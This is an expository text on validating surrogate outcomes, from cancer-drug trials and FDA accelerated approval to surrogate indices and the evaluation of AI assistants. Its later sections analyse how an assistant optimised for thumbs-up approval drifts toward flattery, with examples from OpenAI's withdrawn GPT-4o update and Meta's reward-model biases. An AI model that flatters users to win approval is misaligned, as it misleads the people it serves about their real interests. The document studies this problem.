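Nobody can prove the first criterion with a significance test. After accounting for the surrogate, a study may find no significant effect of treatment on the final outcome simply because it has too few patients. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed estimating how much of the treatment's effect disappears. Let $\beta$ be the effect on the final outcome, and $\beta_S$ the effect that remains when we compare treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value. The *proportion explained* is

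$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

It equals 1 if accounting for the surrogate removes the whole effect and 0 if it removes none.

Freedman and colleagues tried this on a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, in 3,806 middle-aged men. Over about seven years, 6.9% of the men on the drug had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 8.8% of those on a placebo. On the statistical model's scale, the drug's effect was −0.261, and it shrank to −0.131 after the researchers adjusted for cholesterol. Cholesterol therefore explained an estimated half of the effect, but the 95% confidence interval for that share ran from 7% to 591%, so the estimate was almost useless.

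The interval is so wide because the drug's effect, $\beta$, is in the denominator and was only about twice its standard error. A ratio can take almost any value if its denominator might be close to zero. Freedman and colleagues advised using the method only when the effect is at least about four standard errors. If a surrogate explained the drug's whole effect, a study with an effect of two standard errors would have a 39% chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least half, even in the most favourable case they calculated. With four standard errors, the chance would be 92%.

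Buyse and Molenberghs pointed out that if a trial has measured the effect on the final outcome that precisely, researchers hardly need a surrogate. They also showed that the proportion explained is not a true proportion, because it can exceed 1. In two trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, the effect on survival was 0.149 before adjusting for the time until the cancer progressed and −0.051 afterwards, so the proportion explained was 1 + 0.051/0.149 = 1.34, or 134%.

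If both outcomes are normally distributed and measured in standard units, the formula becomes

$$PE = \rho\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ is the treatment's effect on the surrogate and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two outcomes among patients on the same treatment. The formula mixes a fact about patients with a fact about treatments. A value of 0.5 could mean that the surrogate is a mediocre guide to each patient's outcome, or that it is an excellent guide but the treatment affects it only half as much as the final outcome.

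### Two levels of association

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, separated these two facts by using data from several trials. For patient $j$ in trial $i$, their model is

$$S_{ij} = \mu_{Si} + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Sij}$$

$$T_{ij} = \mu_{Ti} + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Tij}$$

$Z_{ij}$ is 1 for patients who receive the new treatment and 0 for the others. The two $\mu$ terms are the averages without the new treatment, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the treatment's effects in trial $i$. The $\varepsilon$ terms are the amounts by which a patient differs from their group's average.

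The *individual-level association* measures whether patients who do better than their group on the surrogate also do better on the final outcome. The *trial-level association* measures whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the final outcome more. In the simplest version of the model, both are squared correlations:

$$R^2_{\text{indiv}} = \operatorname{corr}(\varepsilon_S, \varepsilon_T)^2 \qquad\qquad R^2_{\text{trial}} = \operatorname{corr}(\alpha_i, \beta_i)^2$$

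The trial-level $R^2$ comes from a graph with one point for each trial, with the effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and the effect on the final outcome on the vertical axis. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the effects on the final outcome that the best-fitting straight line accounts for. It is 1 if every point lies on the line, and 0 if the line predicts no better than always guessing the average effect.

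The table gives invented results for two groups of four trials. The effects are improvements in percentage points.

| Effect on surrogate | Effect on survival, first group | Effect on survival, second group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |

In the first group, the best-fitting line predicts effects on survival of 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2. Its squared errors add up to 0.8, compared with 4 for guessing the average of 2 every time, so $R^2$ is 1 − 0.8/4 = 0.8. In the second group, the best-fitting line is flat and $R^2$ is 0. The average improvements in the surrogate and in survival are the same in both groups, but a larger effect on the surrogate predicts a larger effect on survival only in the first.

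A high $R^2$ is not enough by itself. Squaring removes the sign, so $R^2$ would also be high if larger improvements in the surrogate consistently went with smaller improvements in survival. Researchers also need to know how large an effect on the surrogate to look for. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest such effect that would let researchers conclude that the treatment also improves the final outcome.

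Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues applied their method to four ovarian cancer trials with 1,194 patients. Four trials give too few points to fit a reliable line, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a small trial, which gave them 50 points. The trial-level $R^2$ between time to progression and survival was 0.94, and the individual-level $R^2$ was 0.89.

The first figure may partly reflect luck, because some of these points represent very few patients, in one case only two. If the healthier patients in a small hospital happen to receive the new treatment, it will seem to delay both progression and death, even if it does neither. A version of the model that separates this luck from real differences between treatment effects gave an $R^2$ of 0.95, but with a standard error almost six times as large. The practical gain was also modest, because most patients died within a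 year of progression.

In a trial of a drug for an eye disease, the same researchers asked whether patients' vision after six months could replace their vision after a year. The trial-level $R^2$ was 0.69 and the individual-level $R^2$ was 0.48, which they judged too low for a good surrogate, even though both measurements were of vision.

### Three surrogates in cancer

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) brings together several larger analyses. All three surrogates in the table predicted the final outcome for individual patients. *Disease-free survival* is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, and *progression-free survival* is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. *Event-free survival* is a similar measure that starts before surgery. HER2-positive tumours have large amounts of a protein called HER2, which some drugs target.

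| Patients | Surrogate | Final outcome | Trials (patients) | Trial-level $R^2$ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, drugs before surgery | No tumour found at surgery | Event-free survival | 12 (11,955) | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| HER2-positive breast cancer, drugs after surgery | Disease-free survival | Overall survival | 8 (21,480) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Advanced colorectal cancer, older trials | Progression-free survival | Overall survival | 10 (1,744) | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
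| Advanced colorectal cancer, later trials | Progression-free survival | Overall survival | 22 (16,762) | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |

In the first row, tumour disappearance is a good predictor at one level and a poor one at the other. Patients whose tumour had disappeared by the time of surgery had a hazard ratio of 0.44 compared with other patients, so at any given time they were dying or having their cancer return at less than half the rate. A doctor can therefore use the disappearance of a tumour to judge a patient's prognosis. But treatments that made more tumours disappear did not reliably improve event-free survival.

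One possible reason is that doctors respond to the surrogate. Suppose 90% of patients whose tumour disappears are free of cancer five years later, compared with 70% of the rest. Drug A makes the tumour disappear in 50% of patients and drug B in 30%, so after five years 80% of patients on A and 76% of those on B would be free of cancer. Now suppose doctors give stronger treatment after surgery to everyone whose tumour remains, and 90% of these patients are then free of cancer too. The result is now 90% for both drugs, even though A makes more tumours disappear and would have left more patients free of cancer without the stronger treatment.

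Critics of the analysis object that it included only 12 trials, which compared very different treatments in patients with different types of breast cancer. These are reasons to doubt that the true $R^2$ is as low as 0.03. Some critics also argued that the strong association among individuals was enough to justify the surrogate. Buyse, Saad and colleagues reject this argument because patients who were already at low risk may be more likely both to lose their tumour and to survive.

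Disease-free survival was a much better surrogate in HER2-positive breast cancer, although the researchers left out one trial whose result was far from the others. It takes about six years for 20% of these patients to have a recurrence or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die, so a trial that uses the surrogate might finish in half the time.

The colorectal results show that a surrogate can become less reliable. In the older trials, patients whose cancer progressed had few other treatments, so a drug that delayed progression also delayed death. Later patients had more effective treatments after progression, which could prolong survival whichever drug they had received first. The drugs also changed, which may explain part of the fall from 0.98 to 0.46. A review, *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026), found a median $R^2$ of 0.55 for progression-free survival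 in colorectal cancer, compared with 0.92 for disease-free survival at an earlier stage of the disease.

A trial-level $R^2$ therefore describes a set of past treatments and the care patients received alongside them. To use it for a new drug, researchers have to assume that the drug works much like the old ones and that doctors will respond to the surrogate as they did before.

### The surrogate paradox

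In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better final outcome, but the treatment makes the final outcome worse. This can happen in three ways.

The treatment may have a *direct effect* on the final outcome that bypasses the surrogate. In CAST, about 4.6 more patients in every 100 died on the two drugs than on a placebo. If suppressing extra beats had saved one life per 100 patients, the drugs would have had to cause about 5.6 deaths per 100 in some other way. Counting extra beats could not have revealed those deaths.

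*Confounding* can make the surrogate look more important than it is. Suppose half of all heart attack survivors have badly damaged hearts. Of these, 80% have frequent extra beats and 10% die within a year, whether or not they have the extra beats. Of the other survivors, 20% have frequent extra beats and 2% die, again whether or not they have them. Overall, 8.4% of patients with frequent extra beats die, compared with 3.6% of those without. But the damage causes the deaths, so suppressing the beats would save nobody, and a drug that suppressed them would be harmful if it had even a slight risk of its own. Randomly assigning the drug does not remove this confounding, because the extra beats themselves are not randomly assigned.

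The paradox can also arise without direct effects or confounding, because causal effects are not always *transitive*. A treatment may raise the surrogate on average, and raising the surrogate may improve the outcome on average, yet the treatment may still worsen the outcome on average. This can happen if the treatment raises the surrogate in people whose outcome depends on it only a little, and lowers it in people whose outcome depends on it a lot.

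| Share of people | Effect of treatment on surrogate | Effect of each unit of surrogate on outcome | Effect of treatment on outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 40% | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The average surrogate rises by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. Each unit increase in the surrogate improves everyone's outcome, by an average of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.46. Multiplying these averages predicts a benefit of 0.092, but the true average effect on the outcome is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.34.

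The difference is a covariance. Let $a$ be the treatment's effect on a person's surrogate and $g$ the effect of each unit of the surrogate on that person's outcome. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[a\,g] = \mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[g] + \operatorname{Cov}(a, g) = 0.092 - 0.432 = -0.34$$

The covariance is negative because the people whose surrogate rises are those who gain least from it.

In a simple version of this example, everyone's surrogate and outcome would be 0 without treatment. Anyone with a surrogate of +1 then has an outcome of +0.1, and anyone with a surrogate of −1 has an outcome of −1. Once we know a person's surrogate, knowing whether they were treated doesn't help us predict their outcome, so Prentice's first criterion holds. Averaging the surrogate is a mistake, but a researcher who first converted each person's surrogate into the outcome it predicts, as in the *surrogate index* that economists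 use, would get the correct average outcome of −0.34.

The conversion is harder if people start from different levels, because the same surrogate value may be a rise for one person and a fall for another. Researchers observe each person's surrogate value either with or without treatment, not both. They may still be able to separate the people whose values rise from those whose values fall if a recorded trait, such as age, distinguishes the two groups. Otherwise, they have to measure the final outcome to discover the harm.

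### Approval before the evidence is complete

Patients with a fatal disease may not be able to wait for a trial that measures survival. Under the FDA's *accelerated approval*, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on promising early results, often from a surrogate. The company is then expected to run further trials to confirm that patients benefit. After those trials, the FDA can convert the approval to a regular one, or the drug can be taken off the market.

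The FDA accepts the disappearance of breast tumours as grounds for accelerated approval because it considers this surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict long-term outcomes, but it requires evidence on those outcomes for full approval. Buyse, Saad and colleagues call this position ambiguous because the trial-level evidence does not support the surrogate. They still think doctors can defend it, since knowing whether a patient's tumour has disappeared helps them choose that patient's next treatment. Bodies that decide whether a health service should pay for a drug may want stronger evidence. Weir and Taylor quote guidance from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence that an association between the surrogate and the outcome among patients is not sufficient by itself.

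Liu, Cliff and colleagues studied how often later trials confirmed the benefit of cancer drugs that the FDA had given accelerated approval. The FDA granted 129 such approvals between 2013 and 2023 (OncLive, 2024), and 46 of them had more than five years of follow-up. Only 20 of the 46 (43%) had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, but the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, so it converted at least nine without a demonstrated benefit. According to Fortune (2024), the FDA has sometimes accepted less definitive evidence for full approval.

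The American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* reports that, of the other 26 drugs, ten had left the market and seven were still in trials after a median of 6.3 years. Over the study period, the time before an ineffective drug left the market fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years, while the time before a drug's accelerated approval was converted to regular approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years. Starting confirmatory trials early may help. In a later study, the FDA converted approvals faster when the confirmatory trial was already under way at the time of accelerated approval, and also when the trial went on to show a meaningful benefit, according to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025).

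More cancer drug approvals now rest on studies without a comparison group. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that such studies supported 12.9% of approvals between 2006 and 2010 and 37.2% between 2021 and 2025. These studies cannot directly estimate how much longer patients go without progression than they would on another treatment, so they add no points to the plot of effects across trials.

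Even a confirmatory trial may not measure the final outcome. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, none of the 28 conversions between 2013 and 2020 relied on response rates (the share of patients whose tumours shrink), but seven of the 19 between 2021 and 2023 did. In the 2026 review of colorectal cancer, the median trial-level $R^2$ between response rates and survival was 0.33.

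## Substitute outcomes for judging assistants

An assistant's effect on someone's education or career may take years to appear. A company that has to judge the assistant within weeks needs a surrogate, as medical researchers do, and it usually has many early measures to choose from. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) shows how to combine such measures into a single prediction of the final outcome.

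### The surrogate index

The method uses two samples. In the *experimental sample*, researchers know each person's treatment $W$ and early outcomes $S$, but the final outcome $Y$ hasn't happened yet. In the *observational sample*, often a set of older records, they know $S$ and $Y$ but not the treatment. Both samples include background traits $X$, such as age.

The *surrogate index* is the average final outcome in the observational sample among people with given early outcomes and traits:

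$$\mu_O(s,x) = \mathbb{E}_O[\,Y \mid S = s,\, X = x\,]$$

The researchers calculate this prediction for everyone in the experiment. If the experiment assigned treatment at random, the estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' average predictions:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_E[\mu_O(S,X) \mid W = 1] - \mathbb{E}_E[\mu_O(S,X) \mid W = 0]$$

Suppose that in a trial, smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, the graduation rate is 0.4 percentage points higher for each extra point in maths and 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. The index predicts that smaller classes will raise the graduation rate by 5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2 percentage points.

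The estimate is correct under three assumptions.

| Assumption | Meaning | How it could fail for class sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | In the experiment, treatment is random among people with the same traits | Parents move their children into the smaller classes |
| Surrogacy | Once we know the early outcomes and traits, the treatment does not help predict the final outcome | Smaller classes also improve social skills, which the tests do not measure |
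| Comparability | People with the same early outcomes and traits have the same prospects in both samples | Graduation has become harder since the older records |

Surrogacy is Prentice's first criterion applied to a set of early outcomes. It is more plausible for a set than for a single measure because a treatment may work through several channels. But Athey and colleagues proved that the assumptions cannot be tested with the two samples alone, since no one's record includes both the treatment and the final outcome. If surrogacy is the only assumption that fails, and the treatment changes the final outcome by at most $c$ among people with the same early outcomes and traits, the estimate is wrong by at most $c$, but someone must still decide how large $c$ could be.

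### Nine years of employment from six quarters

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a late-1980s job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside, a trial randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next 36 quarters (nine years), the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

The researchers then treated Riverside's long-term results as unknown. They built an index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, using employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters, and applied it to Riverside.

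| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (percentage points) | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 36 | 6.4 | – |

Someone who assumed that the effect of the first six quarters would last would have predicted almost twice the true effect, because the programme's benefits faded. The index came close to the true effect, and its prediction for earnings was also good, at $239 a quarter compared with a measured $249.

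Because the nine-year results were available, the researchers could also check the assumptions. With six quarters of data, they found no sign that surrogacy failed. Comparability did fail, because people in Riverside had slightly different long-term employment from people elsewhere with the same early outcomes and traits. Such a difference does little harm if it is the same for treated and untreated people, because it cancels out when we compare them.

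The test is less reassuring about a programme whose long-term results are unknown. After one quarter, the index predicted an effect of 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.2, but the true effect was almost six times the predicted one. The standard error accounts for chance but not for the failure of an assumption. Athey and colleagues therefore recommend building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies.

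### Predicted outcomes in policy evaluation

Off-policy methods can use a predicted final outcome in place of the logged score. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) proved in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* that if the conditions for this prediction to give the right average effect hold, it can also be used to evaluate and choose policies. Choosing a policy requires somewhat weaker conditions, because an error that raises every option's predicted value equally does not change which option is best.

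Yang and colleagues used the method to decide which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. In the first experiment, with about 45,000 subscribers, the discount lowered the weekly price from $6.93 to $4.99 for eight weeks. The index predicted long-term revenue from six months of payments and reading. The resulting policy did about as well as one based on the long-term revenue the newspaper later observed. However, a later review of industry practice notes that this comparison had low statistical power. Yang and colleagues estimate that the approach was worth $4–5 million over three years.

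Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, drop the surrogacy assumption. They divide the expected final outcome into a part that the early outcomes $s$ can predict and a part that also depends on the action $a$:

$$q(x,a,s) = g(x,s) + h(x,a,s)$$

Surrogacy is the special case in which $h$ is always zero. For an assistant, $h$ could represent the harm from a flattering reply that earned the same thumbs-up as an honest one. The method fits a model $\hat h$ to old records that include the final outcome $y$, and estimates the candidate's value as

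$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\pi(s_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(s_i \mid x_i)}\big(y_i - \hat h(x_i,a_i,s_i)\big) + \hat h(x_i,\pi)\right]$$

where $\hat h(x_i,\pi)$ is the average of $\hat h$ under the candidate. The weights compare how often the two policies lead to each early outcome, instead of how often they take each action. In the career adviser's log, users rated 62% of the old assistant's replies as good, and the estimate for the candidate was 67%. A record with a good rating therefore gets a weight of 0.67/0.62 ≈ 1.08, and one with a bad rating gets 0.33/0.38 ≈ 0.87. With weights this even, 1,000 records have an effective sample size of about 990, compared with 390 when the weights came from actions. On data from a music streaming service, the method estimated long-term outcomes more accurately than other methods that avoid a long experiment.

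An assistant also keeps acting after the early measurement. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (Nam, Nie and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two policies that lead to identical situations until the last step, where one earns 100 and the other nothing, so no early measurement could distinguish them. The paper's method assumes that people with the same experience so far will have the same later outcomes, on average, under the old and new policies. In simulations of HIV and sepsis treatment, it predicted a new policy's value well from the first 10% of the treatment period.

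*Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (Nam, Chandak and Brunskill, 2024) considers policies that can do something new, such as educational software that adds a chat with an AI tutor. Its method predicts long-term results from the situations people reach, so old records can help even if they contain no such chats. But those records must include similar situations, and students who have relied on an AI tutor for a month may be in a situation no earlier student was in.

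### Early metrics in online experiments

Internet companies run enough experiments to check how often early results lead to the right decision. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. The researchers used a measure from each member's first 14 days to predict its value over 63 days, and assumed that Netflix would launch any version with a significant positive effect.

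The 14-day prediction and the 63-day result led to the same decision about 95% of the time. Of the versions the prediction favoured, 79% qualified after 63 days, and it favoured 65% of all the versions that qualified. These figures imply that only about a tenth of the versions qualified, so never launching anything would have agreed with the 63-day results about 90% of the time. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, so the two measures overlap. It is more impressive that the prediction never favoured a version whose 63-day effect was significantly negative.

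*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix estimated how much several rules for deciding what to launch would have improved its main long-term metric across 123 past tests. The company then adopted a new early metric.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. Most participants thought that early and late effects rarely have opposite signs, although systematic public evidence is scarce. The exceptions were mostly in pricing, aggressive monetization of games, and changes to content quality.

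| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality checks from its ranking of posts | About 0.4% more posts viewed after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |

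Replacing honest advice with flattery is also a change to the quality of content, so the general rarity of reversals is weak evidence about this change. The final outcomes in these studies are business results such as activity and revenue, which an early metric can predict accurately without showing whether a user received good career advice.

### The objection that nobody measures the final outcome

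This gap suggests an objection to any surrogate for an assistant's value:

1. To validate a surrogate, researchers must compare treatments' effects on it with their measured effects on the final outcome.
2. For an assistant, the final outcome is how well things go by the user's hidden objective, which nobody measures.
3. Therefore, nobody can validate a surrogate for an assistant's value.

Participants in the workshop accepted the first premise for their own platforms and agreed that nobody can validate an index without running at least some long experiments. A plausible account of how a surrogate leads to the final outcome is not enough. Cardiologists had such an account when they prescribed drugs for extra heartbeats, and the drugs increased deaths.

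The second premise is too strong for some uses. A maths student may want many things from a tutor, but usually wants to be able to solve problems alone, and an exam can measure that. Let $M$ be the measured part of what a user values, $k$ its weight and $U$ everything else. The difference in value between two assistants is then

$$V(\pi_B) - V(\pi_A) = k\,\Delta M + \Delta U$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average difference that B makes relative to A. Researchers can validate a surrogate for $M$ and use it to predict $\Delta M$. If B raises exam marks by 6 points, each point is worth one unit, and the cost to students' sleep and other subjects cannot exceed four units, B is better. The trial supplies the 6, but the weight and the limit of four are judgements.

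Medicine needs similar judgements, because patients care about their quality of life as well as survival. The objection therefore applies to drugs too, to some extent. But almost everyone agrees that survival matters a great deal, and some uses of assistants have no measure that is as widely accepted. For example, earnings would be a poor measure for the accountant, because becoming a teacher would lower her pay even if it were the right decision.

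### Practice scores and exam scores

A partial final outcome can also expose a bad surrogate. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested AI tutors based on GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high school students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish school in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions. Some students had GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, others had GPT Tutor, whose instructions included safeguards for learning, and a control group had no AI.

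During practice, students with GPT Base earned grades 48% higher than the control group's, and students with GPT Tutor earned grades 127% higher. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base earned grades 17% lower than the control group's. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm. Judging the assistants by practice grades would therefore have correctly ranked GPT Tutor above GPT Base, but wrongly ranked GPT Base above no assistant at all. The students' own judgment was not a reliable check either, because those who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication.

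Practice scores normally help predict exam scores because both depend on what a student knows. An AI tutor can raise a practice score without adding to that knowledge. Bastani and colleagues found that students tried to use GPT Base as a "crutch".

Later studies show the harm is not inevitable. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. A random half of the sessions allowed AI. All students took a test without AI immediately afterwards, then completed another test and essay a week later. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), students on a mathematical proof course got access to an AI tutor at different times. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises three further experiments on maths and reading.

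| Study | Work done with AI | Later work without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Grades 48% higher | Grades 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Grades 127% higher | Harm largely prevented |
| Contractor and Reyes | Essays 0.34 standard deviations better | Test scores 0.21 standard deviations higher after a week |
| *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* | Homework 0.23 standard deviations better | No gain in exams |
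| Experiments in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* | Better performance | Worse performance and less persistence |

Work done with AI improved in every row, while later work without it improved, stayed the same or worsened. Better assisted work therefore doesn't reliably show even whether AI helped or harmed learning. Engagement can mislead in the opposite way. In *The GPT Surprise* (2024), offering GPT-4 in a large coding class reduced engagement, but exam scores rose among the students who adopted it.

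How students use the AI may be a better surrogate. Contractor and Reyes used chat logs to classify 61% of AI users as working with the AI, such as by asking for explanations, and 9% as having it do the work for them. Students who had the AI do the work submitted better essays in the first session, but their advantage had disappeared a week later. Since students chose how to use the AI, the difference may partly reflect differences between the students themselves. A company could test this surrogate by randomly assigning users to versions that encourage different uses, as the maths trial did with its two tutors.

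### How optimisation weakens a measure

A surrogate that was accurate when researchers tested it can stop being accurate once a developer trains an assistant to improve it. Suppose each reply has a quality $q$ and an amount of flattery $f$. Users' approval is $m = q + f$, but the reply's true value is $v = q - f$. If quality and flattery vary independently, the correlation between approval and value is

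$$\operatorname{corr}(m,v) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q) - \operatorname{Var}(f)}{\operatorname{Var}(q) + \operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

Suppose quality has a variance of 4 and flattery a variance of 1 among the old assistant's replies. The correlation is then (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6, so approval is a useful guide. The developer then trains the assistant to increase approval. At first, the easiest way to do this is to correct mistakes, but once those are gone, only flattery can increase approval further.

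| Stage of training | Quality | Flattery | Approval | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Early | 7 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Later | 8 | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| Late | 8 | 6 | 14 | 2 |

Approval rises throughout, but value peaks early and ends below where it started. If all replies have the same quality after training and differ only in flattery, the variance of $q$ is zero and the correlation between approval and value is −1. Users respond to quality and flattery exactly as they did before, but training has changed which of the two varies between replies.

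The old records used to build the surrogate index are no longer comparable with the new ones. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks on an advert may predict purchases when adverts are informative, but an index based on those adverts will overrate clickbait. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the seller's website, would probably reduce the error. Sigerson and colleagues report a similar example, in which activity seven days after a change predicts activity after 60 days until someone raises the early figure by sending notifications every seven days.

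### Thumbs-up ratings as a training target

Users' thumbs-up ratings helped the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, pass its A/B test. The update had also been trained with a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

Meta reached a similar conclusion about these ratings in a product with a different aim. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted to increase engagement, which it measured by how regularly and how much people used the characters. It trained models to predict users' reactions, including thumbs-up, but found that four biases made these models unsuitable for direct optimisation.

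| What happens in the data | What the thumbs-up model learns |
|---|---|
| Users skip rating an early clarifying question and rate the final answer | To prefer long answers to questions |
| Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common | To prefer flattery |
| Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative ratings | To score the kind of conversation instead of the reply |
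| Users' mood reflects earlier replies | To score earlier satisfaction instead of the latest reply |

An AI career adviser trained on a thumbs-up model might stop asking users about their savings before advising them to resign. Meta instead used its thumbs-up model as one of several scores for selecting training examples.

Even its main reward model, which learned from trained annotators' comparisons of replies, became unreliable when Meta optimised too hard against it. On conversations from public users, this model rated version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was 43.7%. In a seven-day A/B test, the regularity of use hardly changed and the amount of use fell by 2.9%. Meta then decided to keep the model's preference rate below 65%, and engagement rose again with later versions.

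Meta could detect version 12's failure because engagement, its final outcome, was measurable within a week. If version 12 had raised engagement while making users worse off, it would have passed the same test.

### What a library of assistant trials would need

To calculate a trial-level $R^2$ for an assistant, researchers would need multiple randomised trials that each measured the surrogate and an agreed final outcome. The learning studies come closest, but they use different scales, measure the final outcome after different delays, and make different comparisons. For example, in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), 165 British students did at least as well with an AI tutor, whose messages human tutors checked, as with human tutors alone. That result should not be plotted with results from trials that compare AI with no AI.

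The library would also need many trials. With only two, $R^2$ is always 1 if the effects differ, because a straight line can pass through any two points. Even if every trial measured its effects perfectly, an estimated $R^2$ of 0.64 would have the approximate 95% interval shown in the table.

| Number of trials | 95% interval for $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 to 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.38 to 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.51 to 0.74 |

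An index with several components needs at least as many long trials as it has components, according to Sigerson and colleagues, and many companies have too few. The trials should also test similar changes, because an index that works for notifications may fail for rankings. For example, trials of maths tutors would be of little use in building an index for career advisers.

Each trial has to be large, or chance differences between its groups will make the surrogate look better than it is, as they may have done in the smallest hospitals of the ovarian cancer trials. Researchers can check how serious this problem is by randomly relabelling users as "treated" or "untreated". These fake treatments have no effect, but their estimated effects on the surrogate and the final outcome will still tend to be correlated. One remedy is to split each trial's users into two random halves and estimate the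 effect on the surrogate from one half and the effect on the final outcome from the other.

Companies would have to follow people who used unsuccessful versions of the assistant as well as successful ones. They usually stop bad experiments early, so their long trials contain few harmful changes, which are the most important ones for a surrogate to detect. They would also have to follow people who stopped using the assistant, since short experiments mostly include active users.

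Career decisions take years to play out, and a company would normally update its assistant many times in that period. The company would have to keep some users on an old version or treat the whole series of updates as one treatment. If it planned to train later versions on the surrogate, the library would need to include versions trained that way, because results from earlier versions might no longer apply.

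## What people's choices show

Economists often judge whether people are better off by looking at what they choose, without measuring any final outcome. If the accountant chooses to pay for a career adviser, economists would usually infer that she is better off with one. A company has plenty of records of such choices, since its users keep deciding whether to come back, renew a subscription or switch to another assistant.

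### Revealed preference

A *revealed preference* is a preference that an observer infers from what someone chooses. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938, because he wanted a theory of what shoppers buy that did not depend on measuring their satisfaction. A shopper reveals a preference for basket $x$ over basket $y$ if she buys $x$ when she could have afforded $y$. The *weak axiom of revealed preference* says that she then never buys $y$ when she could afford $x$. More generally, if $c(X)$ is the option that someone chooses from a set $X$, the axiom requires that

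$$c(X) = x,\;\; y \in X,\;\; y \ne x \quad\Rightarrow\quad c(X') \ne y \;\text{ for every } X' \text{ that contains } x$$

Suppose the accountant can consult an AI assistant or a human coach at the same price, and she chooses the assistant. The next day she can also choose a book. Her two choices satisfy the axiom if she now picks the assistant or the book, but violate it if she picks the coach, because the assistant was still available.

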